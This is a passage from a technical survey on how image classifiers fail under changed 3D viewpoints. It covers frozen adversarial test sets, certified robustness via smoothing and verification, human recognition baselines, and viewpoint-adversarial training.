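Since running ViewFool took hours per object and model, Dong and colleagues saved its results as a fixed set of adversarial images called ImageNet-V. It has 10,000 images on white backgrounds, 100 for each of the 100 synthetic objects, with viewpoints drawn from the distributions ViewFool found against ResNet-50. Of 40 classifiers, most scored between 70 and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best were a masked autoencoder with a very large transformer (MAE ViT-H), at 49.9%, and Swin-L, at 47.4%.

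ImageNet-V+ is ten times as large as ImageNet-V. Ruan and colleagues made it from 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories, with 100 images per object. This time they searched with GMVFool against ViT-B/16. MAE ViT-H again scored highest of 40 classifiers trained on ImageNet, at only 29.4%. They also tested vision-language models on the set. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), covered in a later section, examines such models under other 3D changes.

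The table compares scores on ImageNet-V+ with accuracy under a fresh search, in which ViewFool ran against the network itself.

| Network | ImageNet-V+ | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-H | 29.4% | not reported |
| Swin-B | 24.0% | 26.1% |
| DeiT-B | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 14.3% | 4.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.9% | not reported |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 12.6% | not reported |
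| ViT-B/16 (source of the images) | 11.8% | 25.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 11.3% | not reported |

ViT-B/16 looks worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V+, but under a new search it is about as robust as Swin-B and far more robust than ResNet-50. ImageNet-V+ is a frozen set of ViT-B/16's own failures, so that network was bound to score poorly on it, while ResNet-50 was penalized only for the failures the two networks share.

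The two columns come from different experiments, so it is harder to tell how much of each difference comes from freezing. ViT-B/16's low score on ImageNet-V+ is, in effect, also the result of a search against ViT-B/16, so freezing alone can't explain why it is 14 points below the fresh search result. The networks in the fresh search had trained on only the 100 relevant categories, whereas those tested on ImageNet-V+ were apparently ordinary ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 categories. The sets of objects probably differed too. For Swin-B and DeiT-B, the frozen images lowered accuracy slightly more than a fresh search did, which makes sense only if the ImageNet-V+ conditions were harder or the fresh search was weak.

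If conditions on ImageNet-V+ were harder for every network, the results for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are stronger evidence that the frozen images overstate accuracy under search, because both networks score higher on them despite the harder conditions. A new search under those conditions would presumably have lowered their accuracy below 8.5% and 4.4%, respectively, which would make the overstatement at least 7 and 10 points.

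### What a frozen set can stand in for

A frozen set measures how well one model's failures transfer to another, and they transfer quite well. Nine other networks misclassified 60 to 90% of images from the viewpoints that Dong and colleagues found against ResNet-50. Searching against ViT-B/16 instead made almost no difference to the error rates of two other transformers, which stayed at about 69% for DeiT-B and 59 to 60% for Swin-B. Many of these viewpoints seem to be hard for image classifiers in general, not just for one architecture. The comparison lacks the nine networks' error rates on random viewpoints of the same objects, which would make these results easier to interpret.

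Accuracy on a frozen set is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for the objects in it, as with any incomplete search, provided that the images stay within V. Ruan and colleagues report the mean over images, but counting only the objects that a network gets right on all 100 images would give a tighter bound without new rendering.

Frozen images still allow precise comparisons between models, as any shared test set does. They are least reliable for comparing the source model with others and for judging models designed after the set's release, which may have fixed the old failures and acquired new ones. A low score on ImageNet-V+ is enough to show that a classifier has a problem with viewpoints, but a fresh search is needed to confirm a high one. At 3 minutes per object, searching 1,000 reconstructed objects would take about 50 hours on one graphics processor, and a sample of 100 would take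 about 5 hours.

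## Guarantees over a range of viewpoints

However long a search runs, it leaves viewpoints untested between the ones it tried. A guarantee rules out failures over a whole range of viewpoints, including those never rendered, and so gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

Researchers have two main ways of obtaining guarantees. Randomized smoothing uses random samples, so its guarantees hold with a stated confidence. Deterministic verification calculates limits on the values each pixel can take as the camera moves, so it has no sampling error.

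### From a majority vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) traces the core idea to two papers from 2019, which added Gaussian noise to pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) instead added the noise to the parameters of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation. This is difficult with flat images because each rotation interpolates and rounds, so rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it by 15. A 3D renderer avoids this problem by drawing the final view directly.

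For a starting viewpoint v, the procedure is:

1. Render a small batch of views at v + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and take the classifier's most common answer, A.
2. Render n more noisy views and count how many of them get the answer A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of A, at the chosen confidence.
4. If p is above one half, the certified radius is r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

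Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The smoothed classifier always gives the majority answer, so it must answer A at every viewpoint less than a distance r from v.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the starting viewpoint by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy views with it, but the new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes A can lose. A loses the most votes if the views classified as A all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight across it. The centre of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary, and the move brings it d/σ standard deviations closer. A's share of the vote is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which exceeds one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since no other arrangement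 is worse, the guarantee holds however the classifier works.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 noisy views of a kettle. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability of a correct answer is at least about 0.925, and Φ⁻¹(0.925) is 1.44. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.144. If the starting viewpoint moves by 0.1, the probability of a correct answer is still at least 67%.

### The largest radius ViewRS can report

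Ruan and colleagues' method, ViewRS, applies this procedure to viewpoints, with a NeRF as the renderer. They use 1,000 samples per object, a failure probability of 0.001 and noise of 0.1. They call the 0.1 a variance in the text but use it as a standard deviation in their formula. They start all objects from the same viewpoint, which they chose because it is natural for most of them.

These settings limit the radius, however good the classifier is. Even if all 1,000 views get the same answer, the true probability of that answer could be slightly below 1. The lower bound is the value of p at which 1,000 agreements in a row would have a probability of only 0.001:

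p^1000 = 0.001, so p = 0.9931 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.46.

The radius therefore can't exceed 2.46σ, or about 0.25. Ten times as many samples would only raise this limit to 3.20σ, or 0.32. Adding more noise would raise it in proportion, but the noisy views would differ more, and the classifier would probably label them less consistently.

| Network | Average radius | Share of the largest possible radius | Certified accuracy |
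|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.081 | 33% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 43% | 41% |
| DeiT-B | 0.158 | 64% | 78% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.167 | 68% | 78% |
| Swin-B | 0.184 | 75% | 85% |

The five networks rank in the same order here as under a fresh ViewFool search. Small differences mean little, because the test set has only about 100 objects.

The average radius is weak evidence that the answers are right. If certified accuracy is the share of objects that a smoothed network gets right, and wrong answers count as a radius of zero, ResNet-50's average can't exceed 0.41 × 0.246, or 0.101. The reported value is 0.105, so the average must include the radii of wrong answers or leave those objects out. A network that called a school bus a harmonica from every nearby viewpoint would also have a large radius, so the radius and accuracy columns need to be read together.

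### What a certificate from ViewRS covers

ViewRS measures each parameter as a fraction of half its allowed range. The three camera angles have ranges of 360, 60 and 140 degrees, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to 18, 3 and 7 degrees. (Ruan and colleagues give the same numbers but swap the first two.) For the camera's position, the same radius corresponds to shifts of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05 units.

A certificate with this radius covers an ℓ2 ball, so the squares of the six changes must add up to less than 0.1², which rules out making all of these changes at once. Turning the camera by 18 degrees in the first angle leaves no room for any other change. If all six parameters change by equal fractions of their ranges, each fraction can be at most 0.1/√6, so the angles can change by only about 7, 1 and 3 degrees.

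Even the largest possible ball, with a radius of 0.246, fills less than 0.002% of the range that ViewFool searches. Covering the full range for one object would take at least 56,000 such balls, or about 56 million renders, even if the balls could fit together without overlapping. ViewRS therefore supports only the narrow claim that the model's answer is stable around one ordinary view. It gives no useful lower bound on worst-case accuracy over the full range.

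That claim also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original may still fail at some viewpoints inside the ball, because the vote can be correct even when a minority of the answers are wrong. ViewFool's failures for the original ResNet-50 and ViewRS's certificates for the smoothed one therefore don't bound the same quantity. Using the smoothed classifier on a real kettle would require many views of it, from a moving camera or a reconstruction.

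The certificates apply only to renders. If a NeRF gets the shape of the spout wrong, the vision model could still give a different answer for a real photograph taken from a viewpoint within the certified ball. A certificate can also be false. At a failure probability of 0.001 per object, the chance of at least one false certificate among 100 objects is at most about 10%.

### Camera movements in a known room

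Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, had earlier used the same principle for small movements of a robot's camera. Their renderer projects a dense cloud of coloured 3D points, one about every 2.5 millimetres, onto the camera image. The method needs such a cloud for the entire room, which they acknowledge can be hard to obtain. They tested it on MetaRoom, a simulated dataset with 20 household objects on a table and 120 test views.

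The theorem covers shifts in all three directions together with a rotation around one fixed axis. It measures each movement relative to its own noise level, so the certified region is an ellipsoid. The general case is more complicated because rotations around different axes do not simply add up. The experiments certify one kind of movement at a time with 99% confidence, using 1,000 noisy camera positions per image.

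The study also tested each network at 100 evenly spaced camera settings and counted an image as a failure if any answer was wrong. This gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for the same images and range as the certificates. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on images with random camera movements.

| Camera movement | Original network, worst of 100 | Smoothed network, worst of 100 | Smoothed network, certified |
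|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or back, up to 10 cm | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways, up to 5 cm | 63.3% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Up or down, up to 5 cm | 84.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll, up to 7° | 86.7% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch, up to 2.5° | 85.0% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw, up to 2.5° | 93.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

The last two columns give close bounds on the smoothed network's worst-case accuracy. For movements forward or back, the bounds differ by one image out of 120. The gap is widest for sideways movements, where about 9% of the images have neither a known failure nor a certificate. The lower bounds could be about a percentage point too high, since 99% confidence per image allows for roughly one false certificate in 120.

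For all six movements, the original network's accuracy in the test at 100 settings was lower than the smoothed network's certified accuracy. The original's true worst-case accuracy is therefore also lower, apart from sampling error. This is direct evidence that a certificate for a smoothed network can't be applied to the network inside it.

These narrow gaps depend on a small range of movement along one axis. The test cameras were 2.8 metres from the centre of the room, so even the 10-centimetre movements were small relative to that distance. With 1,000 samples at 99% confidence, no certificate can extend beyond about 2.6 times the noise level.

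Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing on a real robot arm that identified six objects with a camera in its hand. The smoothed network took a vote over ten camera positions. Its accuracy over the worst of ten small movements was up to 3.5 points higher than the original network's, but only 0.1 points higher for one rotation. They did not calculate certificates for the real arm. Moving the camera to ten positions before every answer would also slow down a working robot.

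### Adding noise to pixels instead

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, add Gaussian noise to the pixels of a single image instead of shaking the camera. The noise gives a guarantee only against small pixel changes, so they also have to relate those changes to camera movement.

One way to guarantee a model's answer over a range of movement is to divide the range into thousands of short steps and render an image at each one. The steps are short enough that, in any view between two neighbouring images, every pixel has the colour it has in one image or the other. Each of these views therefore differs from both images by no more than a known amount. If, at every step, that amount is smaller than the pixel change the model is certified to tolerate, its answer can't change anywhere in the range.

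For movements of up to 10 millimetres, the method needed about 3,500 rendered images, compared with 10,000 for camera-motion smoothing. The saving applies only to rendering. The theorem requires class probabilities for all 3,500 images, and the network must run on many noisy copies of each image to estimate them. However, the images can be rendered in advance, and the smoothed network then needs only one camera picture to give an answer.

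The paper's abstract reports "approximately 80% certified accuracy while utilizing only 30% of the projected image frames". The 80% is relative to the result of the older method, camera-motion smoothing. For forward and backward movements of up to 10 millimetres, the new method certified 39.2% of the images and camera-motion smoothing certified 49.1%. At 20 millimetres, the figures were 30.0% and 47.5%. The new method reached 39.2% with a diffusion model that removed noise from the images. Without the diffusion model, its certified accuracy was 22.3%.

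Camera-motion smoothing scored much lower in the 2023 comparison than the 81.7% it reached in 2022, even though the 2022 range was ten times as wide. Training probably explains much of the difference. The 2022 networks were trained with camera movements, but the 2023 comparison tested both methods on the same networks, which were trained with pixel noise. Certified accuracy depends heavily on whether the network has learned to handle the noise used in the vote, so certification methods are hard to compare when their networks were trained differently.

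One version of pixel-wise smoothing replaces the full point cloud with a single depth image, for example from a depth camera. It needed about 5,900 renders and certified 40.0% of the images at 10 millimetres. It assumes that surfaces hidden in the depth image won't appear in front of visible ones as the camera moves. Hu and colleagues note that their simple projection may differ from a real camera, and they validated the method only in simulation.

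### Bounds without sampling

Deterministic methods remove the small chance of a false certificate. *GSmooth* (2022) lists several earlier ones for changes to flat images, including VeriVis, which tries every possible outcome when the parameters take a finite number of values. Camera positions are continuous, so a verifier has to cover infinitely many images. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* presents what it calls the first deterministic method for camera movement. The method also starts from a dense point cloud, bounds every pixel over the allowed range, and passes the bounds to standard software for verifying neural networks. The paper reports that it needs fewer computing resources than smoothing when the range is small.

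*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) needs no point cloud because it covers only flat scenes, such as traffic signs and runways. When a camera moves in front of a flat surface, a formula called a homography gives the point in the original image that supplies the colour of each pixel in the new one. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel at the centre of the new image comes from a point f·tan(ψ) pixels from the centre of the original, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a one-degree turn gives a shift of 8.7 pixels.

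The colour of each pixel is therefore an explicit, though often very uneven, function of the camera's movement. Durand and colleagues first fit straight lines slightly above and below this function at sampled movements. The function may cross these lines between the samples, so the method calculates the steepest slope the function can have and uses it to bound how far the function could cross each line. Shifting each line by that amount makes it a true bound. The verifier then checks whether any image that satisfies all the bounds would change the network's answer.

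The table shows the share of images verified for camera turns of up to 5 degrees, out of 100 per dataset.

| Rotation | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Larger ranges quickly become impossible to verify. The share of handwritten digits verified under yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10. For a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, only 16% of test images were verified for movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Computing the bounds for CIFAR-10 took about half an hour per image on a laptop.

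Durand and colleagues treat these low figures as evidence that the networks are vulnerable, but an unverified image may have no failure. The bounds include some images that no camera movement would produce, and the verifier may reject a network because of one of them. The verifier also ran out of time on 178 checks for the traffic signs. A direct search over the same camera movements would show how many of the unverified images have a failure.

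Gaussian splatting could extend deterministic bounds to scenes that are not flat. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take as a camera moves continuously through a reconstructed scene. In one example, the camera slides 10 centimetres past a toy bulldozer. The method allows the camera to shift and rotate, and has handled scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussian blobs.

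The hardest part is working out which blob is in front, because the order can change as the camera moves. If red, green and blue blobs could each be in front, a crude bound adds their colours and allows the pixel to be white. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by bounding how much each blob hides every other blob, without sorting them by depth. Their method outputs a range of possible images, so certifying a classifier would still require a network verifier. Wide pixel ranges would make verification harder, for the same reason as in flat scenes.

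## Whether people still recognise the object and the image is realistic

Searches and certificates both take the allowed range V as given. Shu and colleagues require that people could still label the object at every setting in V. In practice, researchers define V by numerical limits on angles and distances, and people could not label the object in some views within those limits. For example, a frying pan seen exactly edge-on looks like a dark bar, and nobody can make out the handle. If a search returns that view and the classifier answers "ruler", it is hard to defend counting the answer as a model error.

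Rendering faults can make an image unrealistic even when people still recognise the object. The underside of a reconstructed teapot may be a grey smear because nobody photographed it, and a virtual camera that comes too close can end up inside the 3D model. The edge-on pan has the opposite problem, since the image is realistic but contains too little information. A failure should therefore count only if people can identify the object and a photograph from the same viewpoint would cause the same error.

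### Why bad images hurt a minimum more than a mean

Suppose 1% of the allowed views of every object are unusable, and a model gets those wrong and all others right. Its average accuracy is 99%, one percentage point below its accuracy on usable views. But if we test 100 random views per object, the chance that at least one is unusable is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Measured worst-case accuracy would then be about 37%, compared with 100% if only usable views were tested.

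A search makes this worse because it is likely to move towards views that make the object unrecognisable. An unusable region much smaller than 1% could then bring worst-case accuracy close to zero.

### People with unlimited time and with 40 milliseconds

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people also fail to recognise the images that a network gets wrong. It used 3D models of 51 objects from different ImageNet categories, shown without a background. EfficientNet-L2, the most robust network in Abbas and Deny's study, classified 180 random rotations of each object. For each object, the researchers kept one upright image, one rotated image that EfficientNet got right and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the set has 147 images instead of 153.

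Twenty-four observers chose between two names for each image. The wrong name was EfficientNet's mistaken answer or, if it had classified the image correctly, usually its second guess. Half of the observers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering pattern then interrupted further visual processing. Afterwards they saw the same images again with no time limit, and took 2 seconds on average. Five vision networks and seven vision-language models, which handle text as well as images, took the same two-choice test.

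| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, mean | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

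Guessing would give 50% accuracy. When people had unlimited time, rotation made no measurable difference to their accuracy, while the five vision networks lost more than 30 points. The two Gemini models did not lose as much. Ollikka and colleagues can't say why, since Google has published little about how it trained them. Gemini may have trained on more rotated objects, or even on these 3D models, which were available online.

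People did no worse on the poses that EfficientNet had failed than on those it had got right. Their 98.9% accuracy comes from 12 observers who each saw 32 rotated images, so they gave about four wrong answers in 384. This result also supports using a worst-case score. EfficientNet failed on at least one of 180 rotations for 45 of the 51 objects, so its worst-case accuracy over those rotations is 6/51, or about 12%, and people can identify the object in nearly all the failures behind that figure. The score would hold even if the researchers had picked the clearest failing pose of each object, because it needs only one valid failure per object.

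However, the two-choice format makes the task easier, as Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge. An observer who can't name a strange metal frame may still recognise it as a stretcher rather than a matchstick when shown both names. Their result shows that the images contain enough information to reject the network's answer, but not that people could name the objects unprompted. The poses were also random rotations, so the result doesn't establish that people would recognise views found by an optimised search.

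### Grading images by the viewing time people need

Whether people recognise an object depends on how long they look at the image, as the drop from 98.9% to 69.8% under brief exposure shows. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) grades test images by minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers identify the object.

The researchers took 2,500 images from each of ImageNet and ObjectNet, all from 50 household categories, and cropped them around the object. Online workers saw each image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, then picked one of 50 category names. Seven people saw each image at each exposure time, and nobody saw the same image twice. After removing faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images.

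People found ObjectNet about as easy as ImageNet, despite its unusual rotations and rooms. They could identify most images in both sets after very short exposures. Most models were much less accurate on images that people needed longer to identify. In a laboratory version with 200 images and 12 participants, people were nearly 100% accurate with 10 seconds per image, and only slightly less accurate on the hardest images. This fits the preliminary human score of 95% on ObjectNet. Cropping the images also removed the doubt about which object people were naming.

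Grades for single images are noisy. If 60% of all people could identify an image at 100 milliseconds, a majority of seven viewers would do so only 71% of the time. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between how long people take to recognise an image and existing annotations of pose, lighting and similar properties. A researcher therefore can't calculate the grade of a new view from its scene parameters and has to show the view to people. Grading the failures from a typical search is affordable, since a few hundred images cost only hundreds of dollars to grade.

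### Which human standard to use

People checking labels should have as much time as they want, because the question is whether the image contains enough information to identify the object. When observers saw rotated images for 40 milliseconds, they chose the correct one of two names 69.8% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they failed to identify the object, they really identified only about 40% of the images. A filter based on 40-millisecond viewing would therefore discard more than half of the images, although people can identify nearly all of them in two seconds. It would also make the models look better than they are, because most models do worst on the images that people recognise slowly.

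Brief exposures serve a different purpose, which is to compare how people and networks process an image. Limiting viewing time may make the comparison fairer, because a standard network makes one pass through its layers however hard the image is. Ollikka and colleagues found that people limited to 40 milliseconds made different errors from the networks, while the networks' errors resembled one another's. So people and networks may fail for different reasons even when their accuracy under time pressure is similar.

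Viewing times could also make a worst-case score more informative. A model's failure on an image that people identify in 50 milliseconds is harder to excuse than a failure on one that takes them several seconds. Researchers could report worst-case accuracy both for views that people recognise at a glance and for all views that they eventually recognise, so that readers could choose the standard that suits their use.

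### Comparisons with newer models

Several newer studies compare people and models on related abilities, though none repeats the naming test on rotated objects. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 visual tests for which there are scores from healthy adults. On average, the models slightly outperformed people on high-level recognition tests, some of which use varied views of objects. They did much worse than people at simpler-seeming tasks such as comparing the orientation of lines. On 16 to 18 of the tests, each model's score was low enough to count as clinically impaired in a patient. These models also date from 2024, so the study adds more kinds of test but no newer models.

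*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compares people and vision models on a task that doesn't require naming objects. Two of three images show the same object from different viewpoints, and the viewer must pick the image that shows a different object. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9%. DINOv2-Large, a network trained on single images, scored 28.5%. VGGT, which builds on DINOv2 and learned to predict depth and camera positions from several views of a scene, scored 83.0%, not significantly different from people. People are therefore no longer the only ones who can match shapes well across viewpoints, but VGGT can't replace a classifier because it doesn't name objects.

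VGGT's confidence also predicted how hard people found an image set. Human accuracy rose from 63.0% where the model was least confident to 92.5% where it was most confident. A model like this might help researchers decide which search results to show people first, but it should not make the final decision, since it can also fail on certain kinds of image.

People are still much better than models at judging how far an object has rotated. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open-source vision-language models detected that an object had turned with 84.2% accuracy. When roughly estimating the angle, they averaged 39.2%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 88.9%. A model can fail at this and still name the rotated object correctly, so the result doesn't show how these models would do on the test by Ollikka and colleagues.

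### Failures rebuilt in a real room

A vision model's error on a rendered image might not occur with a photograph, even if people recognise the object in the render. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, tested whether errors carry over by rebuilding rendered scenes with physical objects. Their program, 3DB, renders objects with chosen changes of pose, background, camera and so on, and records where a vision model fails. The researchers obtained 3D models of a real studio room and of physical objects, some of which they scanned themselves. They adjusted the surfaces by hand because scanning captures shiny materials badly.

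The researchers selected ten renders of each object, five that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They then placed the real object in the room, used a phone app to line it up with the render, and took a photograph. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement tended to be higher for objects such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for metal ones such as a hammer and a drill.

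Half of the renders were failures, so agreement would have been 50% if results on the renders had been unrelated to results on the photographs. The overall agreement of 85% means that between 70% and 100% of the simulated failures recurred in the photographs. The figure is 70% if the 15% of scenes that disagreed were all failures only in simulation, since they would then make up 30% of the simulated failures, and 100% if they were all failures only in the photograph.

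A failure that occurs only in rendered images makes a model's worst-case score worse than it should be, while a real failure that the renderer doesn't reproduce makes the score better than it should be. In ViewFool's physical test, filming reproduced the failures for seven of eight objects. The test could detect only the first kind of error because it included no views that the network had got right.

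Applying the 85% to every search would be risky. Leclerc and colleagues chose realistic poses in a room they had modelled closely, and describe their approach as mainly about average-case robustness. A search that keeps the worst of thousands of renders is more likely to select an image with a rendering flaw. Other experiments by Leclerc and colleagues show that the 3D models can also be poor. The bowl was classified correctly only 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4% when rendered on a white background in an easy pose, compared with 84% and 42% for ImageNet photographs of the same categories. If a classifier already fails on the easy view, a failure at an unusual angle can't be attributed to the angle.

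An accurate render can also lack something that usually appears with the object. Mugs in ImageNet photographs often contain coffee. When Leclerc and colleagues filled their rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, ResNet-18 gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. An error on the empty mug may therefore be due as much to the missing coffee as to the viewpoint.

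### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to narrow V before the search starts, as Dong and colleagues did when they limited ViewFool's camera angles to keep objects recognisable. Limits set for each object work better than limits shared by all objects, because a camera height that suits a school bus may show a pan edge-on. Limits that are too strict also remove real failures. For example, an emergency vehicle's vision model may have to recognise a bus on its roof, even though that is a rare sight.

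Filtering the results by hand removes unsuitable views that the limits allow. Hendrycks and colleagues did this when they picked clear pictures for ImageNet-A. Mayo and colleagues warn that requiring several annotators to agree quickly tends to remove hard images. Suppose each annotator independently identifies a valid but difficult image 95% of the time. Requiring all four annotators to be right would discard about 19% of such images, while requiring at least three of five would discard only about 0.1%.

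The answers offered to annotators matter just as much. If an image is unrecognisable and annotators choose between two names, at least three out of five will be right by luck half of the time. With 50 names, this would happen less than once in 10,000 images. Asking "Is this a kettle?" is worse than either, because people who have just read the word can see a kettle in almost anything. Mixing in random views that did not come from the search also helps, as long as annotators aren't told which are which. If they reject 20% of the found failures but only 2% of the random views, the search is favouring unusable images.

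Blurred renders are easier to remove automatically. A program can measure how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and discard images that fall below a threshold. The threshold should be based on good renders of the same object, because a plain plate has few sharp edges even in a good render. Researchers can also exclude viewpoints far from every photograph used to fit a reconstruction, which would have ruled out the teapot's smeared underside.

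Another check is to move the camera slightly and see whether people still recognise the object and the model still fails. Like ViewFool's search for whole regions of viewpoints, this guards against errors that a rendering flaw causes at one exact viewpoint. But it can't show that people would recognise a pan seen edge-on, because they may recognise the pan after a ten-degree tilt and still be unable to identify the original view. It also removes genuine failures that occur only within a tiny range of viewpoints, so the result is no longer strictly a worst-case score.

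### Correcting the score when people reject 20 failures

Suppose a search over 200 objects stops on each object at the first failure, and finds failures for 100 of them. Worst-case accuracy then appears to be at most 50%. People look at the 100 failure images and reject 20 because they can't identify the object.

| Stage | Objects with a valid failure | Objects without one | Ceiling on worst-case accuracy |
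|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone, nothing checked | 100 (assumed) | 100 | 50% |
| After people reject 20 | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| After searching those 20 objects again | 92 | 108 | 54% |

If V contains only recognisable views, the model might be right on every allowed view of the 20 objects, and its worst-case accuracy would then be 60%. The ceiling should therefore be 60%, not the original 50%, provided that the people judged the images correctly.

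But the 60% is too generous, because it counts the 20 objects as if the search had finished and found no failures. The search stopped early on each of them, at an image that doesn't count, and might have found a valid failure with its remaining budget. It therefore has to continue on these objects. In the last row it finds valid failures for 12 of the 20, which lowers the ceiling to 54%. Depending on how many it finds, the final figure could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

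The second search needs to exclude the rejected views and those near them, or it will probably find the same failures again. People then have to check its results too, and this repeats until they reject nothing or the budget runs out. Saving several well-separated failures per object in the first search reduces this work, since one may be valid even if the others are not.

Dropping the 20 objects would give 100/180, or about 56%. This happens to be close to the figure after the second search, but it isn't an upper bound for the original 200 objects. Dropping objects would also make comparisons between models unfair, because each model would be tested on a different set.

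The same 20 bad images would hardly affect an average over planned images. With 100 views of each of the 200 objects, they make up 20 of 20,000 images, so they could change average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

When a search returns too many failures to check them all, people can check a random sample. If a search found failures for 700 of 1,000 objects and people rejected 20 of 100 sampled images, about 140 of the 700 failures would be invalid. The estimated ceiling on worst-case accuracy would rise from 30% to 44%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The sample can correct the score but identifies only 20 of the roughly 140 objects that need another search.

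## Training on worst-case viewpoints and its effect on both scores

If average accuracy and accuracy under search depended on the same ability, training that greatly improves one should also improve the other. Data from Ruan and colleagues can be used to test this. Their method, Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT), trains a classifier on viewpoints where GMVFool finds that it fails. They tested the trained networks both under a new search and on ObjectNet.

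### How VIAT works

VIAT treats training as a min-max problem:

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[ L(f_W(R(oᵢ, v)), yᵢ) ] + λ H(pᵢ) }, with v drawn from pᵢ.

The inner maximisation is the GMVFool search, which finds a distribution pᵢ of viewpoints where the loss is high for each object oᵢ. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights, W, to lower the loss at those viewpoints.

Solving this exactly would mean searching every object again after each change of the weights, which would take far too long. VIAT approximates it with IM3D, the collection of 1,000 synthetic objects that also supplied ImageNet-V+. Nine of the ten objects in each category are for training and one is for testing. The procedure has four steps:

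1. Run GMVFool for 50 steps on each of the 900 training objects, against a network already trained on ImageNet photographs.
2. In each later epoch (one round of training), pick one object per category at random and continue its search for ten steps against the current network. The other objects keep their old distributions.
3. For each object, draw a viewpoint from its own distribution or, half of the time, from that of another object in the same category, and render the object from there.
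4. Mix the renders with ImageNet photographs in a ratio of 1:32, update the weights on the mixture, and return to step 2 until 60 epochs have passed.

Ruan and colleagues share distributions within a category because the distributions narrow late in training, and the network then overfits to a few viewpoints. Sharing gives each object more varied views. It works because networks tend to fail at similar viewpoints for objects of one category, as with the four sofas. Sharing probably also helps when an object's own distribution is outdated. With nine training objects per category, each object gets a new search only about once in nine epochs, and by then the network may no longer fail at the viewpoints the last search found.

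### Fifty points under search and one and a half on ObjectNet

The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Accuracy under search is the network's accuracy on images from the viewpoints that GMVFool found. The ImageNet column covers the 100 training categories, and the ObjectNet column covers only those that are also in ObjectNet.

| Training | ImageNet | Under GMVFool search | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
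| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 35.9% |
| With renders from ordinary views | 85.8% | 19.3% | not reported |
| With renders from random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 36.0% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 37.4% |

VIAT raises accuracy under search by 50.6 points but accuracy on ObjectNet by only 1.5. ImageNet accuracy barely changes, probably because 32 of every 33 training images are still ordinary photographs. VIAT also raises the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 under search from 29.1% to 83.1%, while lowering its ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points.

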